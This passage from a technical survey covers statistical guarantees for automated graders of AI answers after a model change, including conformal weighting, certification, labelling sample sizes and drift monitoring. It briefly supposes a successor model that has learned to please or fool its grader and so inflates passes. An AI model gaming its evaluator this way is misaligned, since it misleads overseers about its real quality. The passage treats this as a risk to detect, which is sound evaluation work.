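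Shihab and Afrin found these matches by comparing results on labelled test data, so a team couldn't have known in advance that 98% was the right target. CS-WCP has a fairly small advantage here because it gets its extra caution from the group counts, which a team has.

The natural sets are also close to useless. They contain 1.87 labels on average, so the grader gives a single label for only about one answer in eight. The rule described earlier, which ignores the data and returns either both labels or none, would reach the same coverage with an average of 1.92 labels.

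Shihab and Afrin compared labels from the two populations and found that the relation between groups and labels had changed in 71 of the natural transfers and none of the constructed ones. Much of the remaining undercoverage may therefore come from $\tau$ and $\kappa$, which no range of group weights can correct for.

All the labels came from answer keys, fixed rules and the planted errors rather than human preferences, so the experiments don't test whether such groups capture the reasons people disagree with a grader.

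### Using the group counts in the calibration set

The weight ranges in the two-group example are wider than they need to be. At the extremes of these ranges, a long answer has eight times the weight of a short one. Long answers then have 67% of the total weight across the 200 labels, even though the interval for the successor's long share ends at 52%. This gives an estimated false-pass rate of 15%, compared with 12.8% for a long share of 52%.

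The excess comes from treating the earlier model's share of long answers as unknown. The team doesn't need that share, because it can count the long answers in the calibration set. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) uses these counts. If group $k$ makes up a share $q_k$ of the successor's answers and has $n_k$ labels, each of its labels gets a weight of $q_k/n_k$. Each group's total weight then equals its share of the successor's answers, whatever the earlier model's true shares are. The threshold is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the weighted scores, with no extra weight for the new answer, so every answer has the same threshold.

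For known $q_k$, they prove that coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\max_{k:\,n_k>0}\frac{q_k}{n_k} .$$

If half of the successor's answers are long and the calibration set has 40 labeled long answers, the loss is at most $0.5/40=0.0125$, or 1.25 percentage points. The proof relies on a new long answer being exchangeable with the long answers in the calibration set. Swapping it with one of them moves only that label's weight, so the loss can't exceed the largest weight of any single label.

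This is much better than the weight-error bound, which permits a loss of order $\sqrt{K/n}$ with $K$ equally common groups and shares estimated from about $n$ answers. If there are always ten answers per group, that loss stays the same as the team adds groups and answers, while Bhattacharyya and Barber's bound shrinks towards zero.

A single group with few labels can still pull coverage below the target. In the paper's constructed example, the group with the fewest labels has all its scores near the threshold. With five equally common groups, one label in that group and an 80% target, coverage is only 70%. The paper describes such a case as unlikely in practice, where the loss of coverage probably depends more on the average number of labels per group.

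If groups with no labels make up more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the successor's answers, the threshold is infinite. For continuous labels, Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that every method with a distribution-free guarantee must then give sets of infinite expected length.

If the team estimates the $q_k$ from $m$ unlabelled successor answers, coverage falls by at most a further $1/(m+1)$. For a sample of 100, that is about one percentage point, which brings the total loss in the example to at most about 2.3 points. This is surprisingly small, given that the same sample left the share of long answers uncertain by about ten points in either direction.

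This is because the guarantee also averages over the unlabelled samples a team might draw. The 100 sampled answers and the new one are exchangeable, and adding the new one to the count changes the estimated shares by at most $1/101$. Samples with too many long answers offset the coverage lost on samples with too few. The average doesn't protect a team that happened to count 40 long answers when the true share is 50%.

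CS-WCP protects that team because, whenever its intervals are right, coverage is at least $1-\alpha-\tau-\kappa$ for the unlabelled samples in hand, averaged only over calibration sets and new answers. For a team that needs only a marginal guarantee, group-weighted conformal prediction is probably the better choice, because it avoids most of the widening. The experiments don't settle this, because Shihab and Afrin ran a version with estimated group weights but not the full method. They list the comparison as future work.

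### A separate range for each answer's weight

The random discarding described earlier, which turns weighted labels into an ordinary sample, comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*. They also extend it to uncertain weights. The team needs a lower and an upper limit for the weight of every calibration answer, such that all the limits are right with probability at least $1-\delta_w$. For each candidate threshold, it then assumes the worst:

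1. Give each answer whose human label falls outside its prediction set the largest possible weight.
2. Give every other answer the smallest possible weight.
3. Discard answers at random according to these weights and apply the binomial bound to the rest, as before.

The chosen threshold keeps the error rate within the limit with probability at least $1-\delta_C-\delta_w$, where $\delta_C$ is the failure probability allowed for the binomial bound. Unlike the two group methods, this method gives a high-probability guarantee for the calibration labels used.

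The worst case is harsher than in CS-WCP because two answers in the same group can get different weights. In the example, the wrongly passed long answers would each have a weight of 4.4 and the other long answers 0.95. This raises the estimated false-pass rate to 27.5%, compared with 15% when all long answers share a weight. The higher estimate is needlessly pessimistic if the weight depends only on the group, but it provides some protection if hidden differences within a group make some answers much more common under the successor.

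To get the limits, Park and colleagues train a classifier to separate old cases from new ones, sort the cases into ten bins by its output, and compute exact confidence intervals for the shares of old and new cases that fall in each bin. The method also requires an assumption about how smoothly the two distributions vary within bins.

The tests used image classification, with an error limit of 10% and a failure probability of one in 100,000. Without weights, the average error rate exceeded the limit on five of nine test distributions and reached 36% on one of them. Standard weighted conformal prediction with classifier weights also exceeded the limit on five, but never by more than 1.6 percentage points. The method with weight ranges had error rates between 5% and 8% on all nine.

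The ranges made the sets larger. For sketches, the average set held 40 of the 345 possible labels, compared with 19 for standard weighted conformal prediction. For infographics, it held 216, partly because the classifier was wrong on 71% of those images. The calibration sets contained 20,000 or 50,000 images, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen with 200 labeled examples.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) adapts the approach to settings where the share of each label changes but the distribution of cases within each label doesn't. The Rogan-Gladen correction relies on the same assumption when applied to a grader. The paper's method needs only one weight range per label, so a pass/fail grader needs two.

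### Weights that may be wrong by a stated factor

Confidence intervals account for limited samples, but the weights can also be wrong because the description leaves something out. Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on this error and works out the worst result within that limit. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, apply this to conformal prediction for causal questions, where an unrecorded feature may affect both who receives a treatment and how they respond.

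A simple version for graders starts, like the proof of the weight-error bound, from the hypothetical successor for which the estimated weights would be exact. Suppose that no kind of labelled case is more than $\Gamma$ times as probable under the real successor as under the hypothetical one. Then no error can be more than $\Gamma$ times as common either, so

$$\text{true error rate}\ \le\ \Gamma\times\text{error rate under the estimated weights} .$$

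To keep the error rate below $\alpha$, the team runs the weighted method with a limit of $\alpha/\Gamma$. If $\alpha$ is 10% and $\Gamma=1.5$, that limit is 6.7%.

The bound also covers conditional shift, because a "labelled case" includes the human label. In the earlier example of a successor that had learned to please its grader, people rejected 15% of the answers with a score of 0.9, up from 5%. Rejected answers with that score were therefore three times as common as the weights implied, so $\Gamma$ is 3. The true false-pass rate was 12%, three times the weighted estimate of 4%.

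A factor such as $\Gamma$ is more useful than an additive limit such as $\kappa$ when errors are rare. If the weighted estimate is 1%, a $\Gamma$ of 3 allows a true rate of up to 3%, while a $\kappa$ of 8 points allows up to 9%. But $\Gamma$ must hold for every kind of case, so it would be infinite if the new model made a type of error that the earlier model never made.

As with $\kappa$, unlabelled answers can't establish an upper limit on $\Gamma$. A team can instead report how large $\Gamma$ would have to be before the guarantee fails. With an estimate of 4% and a limit of 10%, that value is 2.5. Whether a factor of 2.5 is plausible depends on how the developers trained the successor, and it may well be if they trained it directly against the grader.

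### Promising both accuracy and a minimum share of verdicts

Wider ranges and smaller error limits make the grader refer more cases to people. The joint guarantee in the preprint *Certify or Refuse* requires the grader to issue verdicts on at least a share $\beta$ of the successor's answers, with at most a share $\alpha$ of those verdicts wrong. If the procedure can't certify both, it issues no certificate.

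Refusing is the only right response when no pass mark can meet the team's requirements. In the running example, the grader passes 62.5% of the successor's answers, and a fifth of those passes are wrong. Suppose the team treats passes as final, wants at least 60% of answers to pass automatically, and allows 10% of the passes to be wrong. If exactly 60% pass, at most 6% of all answers can be false passes, compared with 12.5% now. Raising the pass mark would have to remove 6.5 percentage points of false passes while removing only 2.5 points of passes overall, which is impossible. More data wouldn't help this team, but a better grader or a less demanding promise might.

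The procedure tests each threshold in a list fixed in advance. It uses the weighted labels to compute an upper confidence bound on the errors, with an added margin for mistakes in the weights. It also uses the successor's unlabelled answers, without weights, to compute a lower confidence bound on the share of verdicts issued. If several thresholds pass both tests, it picks the one with the highest lower bound on that share.

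The cost depends on the slack $s$, the difference between the largest share the grader could issue within the error limit and the share $\beta$ that the team demands. Let $g$ be the amount by which the error rate of the last cases added, just before that largest share, exceeds $\alpha$. Apart from constants and logarithms, a team with known weights needs about

$$\frac{\beta}{(g\,s)^2}\ \text{labelled answers and}\ \frac{\beta}{s^2}\ \text{unlabelled ones.}$$

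Halving the slack therefore requires four times as many of each. The preprint includes a proof that the requirement for labelled data is unavoidable even when the distribution doesn't shift.

### Why a cap on the weights isn't enough

These rates assume that the team knows the weights. *Certify or Refuse* proves that a team that knows only a cap on the weights cannot match these rates at any sample size, even when the cap is 2.

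The construction divides some of the answers into many pairs of tiny groups. In each pair, the grader might be wrong on 75% of one group and 25% of the other. The earlier model produces both groups equally often, but the successor produces one three times as often as the other, so their weights are 1.5 and 0.5.

In one scenario, the successor always favours the group with more errors, so the grader's error rate on these answers is 62.5%. In the other, it always favours the group with fewer errors, and the rate is 37.5%. With an error limit of 50% and a required share of 50%, the team should refuse to certify in the first scenario but could safely certify in the second.

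Old labels are evidence of which group in a pair has more errors, and the successor's unlabelled answers are evidence of which group has become more common. Only a pair with both kinds of data can show whether these are the same group. However large the samples are, the pairs can be so numerous and so small that almost none contain both. A procedure that rarely certifies the bad scenario must then often refuse the good one too.

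The labelling rule doesn't change in this construction, so the difficulty is separate from conditional shift. The team can avoid it by fixing a limited number of groups in advance and assuming the weight is constant within each. The procedure then works with estimated weights, but it needs extra data, and the amount grows with the number of groups.

### An audit of 1,024 simulated settings

*Certify or Refuse* simulates 1,024 combinations of shift and sample size, most of them 1,000 times. The procedure issued certificates in 583 of these settings when the weights were known, but in only 8 when they were estimated. None of these certificates was wrong. A plug-in method that used the estimates without safety margins issued certificates in all 1,024 settings, and its violation rate was significantly too high in 662 of them.

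The absence of violations in 8 settings is weak evidence by itself because the procedure issued no certificates in almost all the other settings. A separate run in an easier setting with four groups is more informative because it produced 16,297 certificates with no violations.

Weight estimation explains only part of the gap between 583 and 8, because the two versions also differ in how they divide the permitted failure probability and how they test the share of verdicts. In one example, the version with known weights certified every run from a sample size of 16,384, while the version with estimated weights needed 1,048,576. A team with 200 labels should therefore expect to be refused a certificate. Even at the larger size, the version with estimated weights certified every run only with 4 groups. It certified 72% of runs with 8 groups and none with 16.

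The guarantee also fails if the weights vary within the chosen groups. In a simulation designed to exploit this, the procedure issued invalid certificates, and its own calculations could not have revealed the problem.

The only test on real data used question answering, not grading. For both Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the labelled questions were about Wikipedia passages and the unlabelled ones were about news articles. The guarantee required answering at least 60% of the news questions with at most 10% of the answers wrong. The procedure issued no guarantee in any of the 1,000 runs for each model. Labels examined afterwards suggested that Llama could have answered only about 5% of the questions within the error limit, and DeepSeek about 21%, so withholding the guarantee was justified for both. For Llama, the plug-in method counted the requirement as met in 99.9% of runs, but about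 28% of the answers were wrong.

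## Checking the guarantee with a few labels from the new model

In the question-answering test of *Certify or Refuse*, only labels examined afterwards showed how often Llama's answers were wrong. A team changing models can get this evidence before it relies on the grader by having people label a random sample of the successor's answers. Because the labelled answers come from the successor itself, a guarantee based on them does not require weights, overlap or any assumption about what stays the same. Labelling costs money, so the team needs to know how much a small sample can establish.

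### What a small sample can establish

Ordinary split conformal prediction needs at least nine labels for a finite threshold at 90% coverage. With exactly nine, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores. If no scores tie, coverage averages 90% across samples of nine labels, but about 13% of those samples give a threshold whose true coverage is below 80%.

A high-probability guarantee takes more labels. If the grader's error rate were 5%, a random sample of 59 answers would contain no errors with probability $0.95^{59}=4.8\%$. So 59 labels without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%. Each error in the sample raises the number of labels needed:

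| Errors in the sample | Labels needed to show a rate below 5% | Labels needed to show a rate below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29 |
| 1 | 93 | 46 |
| 2 | 124 | 61 |
| 3 | 153 | 76 |
| 4 | 181 | 89 |

The team has to fix the sample size in advance. If it keeps labelling until the count looks good, the confidence is lower than 95%.

Even a good grader can fail such a test. With 100 labels and a 10% limit, the test allows four errors, and a grader with a true error rate of 5% makes four or fewer only 44% of the time. With 200 labels, it passes about 80% of the time. A failed test is also weak evidence of a bad grader. In the running example, the successor's false-pass rate is 12.5%. A test with 100 labels would almost never certify that rate as below 10%, but it would show that the rate is above 10% only about 18% of the time, so the result would usually be inconclusive.

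The 200 old labels in the example have an effective sample size of 128 after reweighting, so 128 fresh labels should be about as precise. For the false-pass rate, the fresh labels are slightly more precise, with a standard error of 2.9 percentage points against 3.3 for the reweighted old labels. This is because four in five of the successor's false passes are long answers, which have the largest weights. The fresh labels also remain valid if the successor has learned to fool the grader.

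People need to label only the answers that the grader passes, because an answer it fails can't be a false pass. In the example, the grader passes 62.5% of the successor's answers, so a random sample of 128 answers needs about 80 human labels.

### When several answers share a task

These calculations assume independent answers, but that assumption fails in the preprint *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Its graders read records of AI agents attempting tasks such as booking a trip or using a terminal. They automatically reject low-scoring attempts and leave the rest to people. The aim is to have 95% confidence that at most 10% of the rejected attempts were actually successes.

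Many agents attempt the same tasks, and attempts at a hard task tend to fail together. If each task has $m$ attempts whose outcomes have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ labels carry roughly as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. On the terminal benchmark, 520 attempts at 13 tasks were equivalent to about 30 independent attempts. Similarly, if a team labels ten successor answers to each of 20 prompts and the correlation is 0.5, its 200 labels are equivalent to about 36 independent ones.

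On one web benchmark with a 20% limit on the error rate, the usual binomial test let the grader decide 98% of cases. When Gan and colleagues resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of resamples, more than the 5% the test allows. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove the test is invalid, since their simulations with known error rates didn't reproduce the failure.

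Their alternative draws whole tasks with replacement, recomputes the error rate each time, and accepts a threshold only if a high quantile of those rates is within the limit. It has no exact guarantee for a finite number of tasks, but in simulations with 20 or more tasks, the error rate exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials. For a pass/fail grader, a team can avoid the problem by labelling one answer per prompt.

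They also tested trained graders on benchmarks that weren't in the graders' training data. Each threshold still came from labels on the new benchmark, so these tests didn't carry a guarantee from one benchmark to another. With a 10% limit, a grader trained without web data could decide 56% of cases on one web benchmark and 83% on another. On a tool-use benchmark, the corresponding figure was only 4.5%, compared with 29% for a grader trained on that benchmark's own data. Using a large model didn't solve this, as GPT-5.6 Sol could decide 70% of cases on the first web benchmark but none on the tool-use benchmark.

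Each figure comes from a single training run, and a new benchmark is probably a bigger change than a new version of a model. Still, the tool-use result shows that fresh labels can support a valid threshold without making the grader useful. Recalibrating the grader's scores wouldn't have helped either, because the test depends only on how the grader ranks the cases, and the usual recalibration methods don't change that ranking.

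### Refitting the grader's probabilities

Some graders report a probability that an answer is correct, and teams often adjust it with a formula fitted to labels. If the grader reports $s$, temperature scaling and Platt scaling replace it with

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(s)+b\big),$$

where $\text{logit}(s)=\log\frac{s}{1-s}$ and $\sigma$ is its inverse. The first formula has one number to fit and the second has two.

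Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how well such formulas carry over between kinds of task. The preprint covers thirteen graders and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, code and summaries, with 40 questions each. In each of 1,176 transfers, they fitted a formula on 24 answers from one task and tested it on 24 from another. They kept 16 more labelled answers from the new task for auditing or refitting.

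The study examined a shift between tasks, not model versions. It used answers from two small language models, but never fitted a formula on one model's answers and tested it on the other's. The labels came from answer keys, code tests and rules about overlapping text rather than human annotators, and a small language model decided borderline cases.

The test of the weighting method uses artificial shifts built from real grader scores. The table gives Platt scaling's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the adjusted probability and the label, so lower is better.

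| Shift | No weights | Estimated weights | Exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, formula fits badly | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Conditional shift only | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of task | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

In the first row, low-scoring answers were usually right and high-scoring ones usually wrong. Platt scaling can't represent this pattern when it has to preserve the grader's ranking, so its best fit depends on the mix of answers, and weighting helped. Weighting made no difference under conditional shift, as the theory predicts.

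Weighting also made no difference on the real tasks. A classifier could tell the two tasks' questions apart almost perfectly, so overlap failed, at least in the words the classifier used. Yet the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, because all the old questions looked about equally unlike the new task, and their weights were close to 1 after rescaling.

Afrin and Shihab also derive a certificate of failure. If people accept 60% of the answers and the adjusted probabilities average 80%, those probabilities must be wrong by at least 20 percentage points on average. The certificate estimates this gap indirectly by taking the change in accuracy between the tasks and subtracting the change in average probability, any mismatch on the old task, and six margins for sampling error.

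With 1,024 labels from each task, the six margins add up to 33 points, so the observed discrepancy must exceed 43 points for the certificate to prove an error of more than 10. In simulations with known error rates, the certificate detected only 13% of bad transfers at this sample size, and none with 256 labels or fewer. Much of this weakness comes from using the old task as an intermediate step. Comparing accuracy with average probability directly on the new labels involves only two margins, which total 11 points by the same inequality.

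Refitting the formula took far fewer labels. The next table gives the harm rate for the 448 transfers in the main experiment. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the adjusted probabilities had a worse Brier score than the original ones.

| Formula | Fitted on the old task | Fitted on 16 labels from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Platt scaling | 0.34 | 0.12 |

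The paper's main comparison, 0.09 against 0.34, is between results that differ in both formula and labels. With the formula held fixed, new labels helped Platt scaling a lot but temperature scaling only a little, and the 95% intervals for the two temperature-scaling figures overlap almost completely. With so few labels, choosing the simpler formula mattered about as much as getting labels from the new task.

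The adjusted probabilities have no error guarantee, so a team that refits them still has to test the pass mark.

### Monitoring the guarantee as labels arrive

A team that labels some of the successor's answers every week will want to look at the results as they arrive. Repeating an ordinary test after every label gives it too many chances of a false alarm. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, avoid this with a betting scheme. For a grader it works as follows:

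1. When a person labels a new answer, compute its nonconformity score. Using the weighted old labels, find the share of the total weight on scores higher than this one. This share is the p-value, and it is small when the grader has done unusually badly. (The new answer's own weight also counts, multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1.)
2. Start with a wealth of 1. After each label, multiply it by $1+\epsilon(p-0.5)$, where $\epsilon$ is between −1 and 1 and the team chose it before seeing $p$. A negative $\epsilon$ is a bet that p-values will be small.
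3. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 100.

If the weights are exact and there is no conditional shift, the p-values are uniform between 0 and 1. No bet then gains or loses on average, so the wealth is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current one. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so the team can check it after every label.

The proof needs independent p-values. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theorem on this point because earlier versions omitted a condition, which the covariate-shift setting satisfies. In practice, they keep the calibration set fixed once weighting begins, so all later p-values share the same old labels and aren't fully independent. The 1% limit is therefore probably only approximate over a long run.

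Tests of the scheme used three public datasets, with a neural network in place of a grader. After a change in how labels relate to cases, it took between 116 and 190 labelled cases on average to raise the alarm. An earlier method that tracks how often prediction sets miss the label took between 537 and 803.

This bet is slow to detect some failures of a grader's guarantee. Suppose coverage falls from 90% to 80%, but the scores otherwise keep the same distribution. The average p-value then drops only from 0.50 to 0.45, and even with the best constant $\epsilon$, the wealth takes about 350 labels to reach 100. A bet on the misses alone, which doubles the wealth when $p\le0.1$ and multiplies it by $8/9$ otherwise, takes about 100 labels to reach the same wealth.

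An alarm can mean bad weights or a conditional shift. To tell them apart, Prinster and colleagues run a second scheme that uses only the descriptions of the cases. If only the scheme with labels raises an alarm, the likely cause is a conditional shift. This comparison is less useful after a change of model, because the descriptions will usually have changed too, so both schemes may raise an alarm.

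Monitoring without labels takes less work but misses more changes. *SHIFT-JEV*, a preprint by Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), tested monitors on small language models that chose from fixed lists of options while the tasks changed. When only the mix of correct answers changed, monitors based on confidence or on distance from earlier inputs detected at most 1% of cases, while comparing how often the model chose each option detected at least 95%. A team should therefore track its grader's pass rate as well as the grader's confidence, although neither can reveal a conditional shift that leaves both unchanged.

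Saeed and colleagues also set new thresholds with 160 fresh labels per task, a 10% error limit and 90% confidence. On one task, the smaller model then answered 44.5% of cases and got 4.5% of those wrong. On another, it answered only about 1% of cases and got 40% of those wrong. They call certification on 160 labels fragile, but the 40% comes from only about five answers, two of them wrong. A team should check how many verdicts pass its threshold before drawing conclusions from their error rate.

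### Combining old and new labels

A team with 200 old labels can use them to choose a pass mark and keep the new labels for testing it. If the team fixes the mark before seeing the new labels, the chance of a false certificate stays within the binomial test's error rate, however wrong the weights are. Bad weights may still lead to a mark that fails the test or passes too few answers.

Adding the old labels to the test itself is riskier. If there is no conditional shift, 100 fresh labels and the 200 reweighted ones together estimate the false-pass rate about as precisely as 200 fresh labels. But 100 fresh labels are too few to confirm that there is no such shift. The difference between the old and new estimates has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, so a conditional shift that raised the rate by 5 points would usually go unnoticed.

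If the team assumes nothing about conditional shift, the old labels add little in this example. The team could use them to fit a model that predicts labels from answer length, then apply the doubly robust formula from Yang and colleagues with fresh labels in place of weighted ones. The estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are wrong. But length predicts false passes so weakly that the variance falls by only about 5%.

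Other methods combine old and new labels under different assumptions. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) pools labels from several sources, which for a grader could be several earlier models and the successor. It assumes covariate shift and guarantees coverage only up to a small deviation, which the paper bounds. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Regression under Target Shift* (2025) aims for coverage under the assumption behind the Rogan-Gladen correction, that cases with the same label have the same distribution before and after the change. When some new labels are available, it builds its prediction sets mainly from them and uses the old labels to make the sets more informative.

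*Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) allows a conditional shift, which here means a change in how people label. Its method takes a weighted quantile over many old labels and a few new ones. The target is coverage averaged over both samples and the new case. The old labels' weights have to reflect the change in labeling, which a team would have to estimate from its few new labels.

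*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) matches nonconformity scores instead of weighting cases. It maps the scores from a small new sample onto those from a large labelled set, quantile by quantile, then calibrates on the large set's scale. Its experiments include samples as small as 15. With 15 labels alone, the threshold for 90% coverage is the largest score, and no finite threshold guarantees 95%. The large set fills in the gaps between the new scores. Coverage is close to the target when the two score distributions are similar, and the paper bounds the loss of coverage when they aren't, so a successor with new kinds of error would weaken this guarantee too.

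### A procedure for a model release

Before collecting labels, the team should write down which error it wants to limit, the limit and the confidence level. For a 10% limit on the false-pass rate with 95% confidence, it can then proceed in this order:

1. Fix the grader's version and settings, and rescore the earlier model's stored answers.
2. Run the successor on a random sample of users' prompts and grade its answers. Check which kinds of answer are missing or very rare among the old labels, and send those kinds to people.
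3. Estimate the weights from answers outside the calibration set, and check the effective sample size before capping any of them. Use the weighted labels to choose a pass mark with some margin below the limit. If too few effective labels remain, pick a cautious mark by judgement, since the next step will test it.
4. Draw a new random sample of the successor's answers, one per prompt, and ask people to label the ones that pass without showing them the grader's score. Labels from cases that the grader referred to people can't replace this sample, because they contain no passes.
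5. Count the false passes. In a sample of 200 answers, 12 or fewer certify the pass mark.
6. If there are more, use the labels to recalibrate. Unweighted conformal risk control on the new labels gives a pass mark with a marginal guarantee. For a high-probability guarantee, the team has to test the new mark on another random sample, and it should divide the permitted 5% between the two attempts in advance. If no useful mark passes, people have to review the answers.
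7. After release, keep labelling a small random share of the answers and run the betting scheme on them. If it raises an alarm, return the grader's passes to human review and repeat the audit from step 4.
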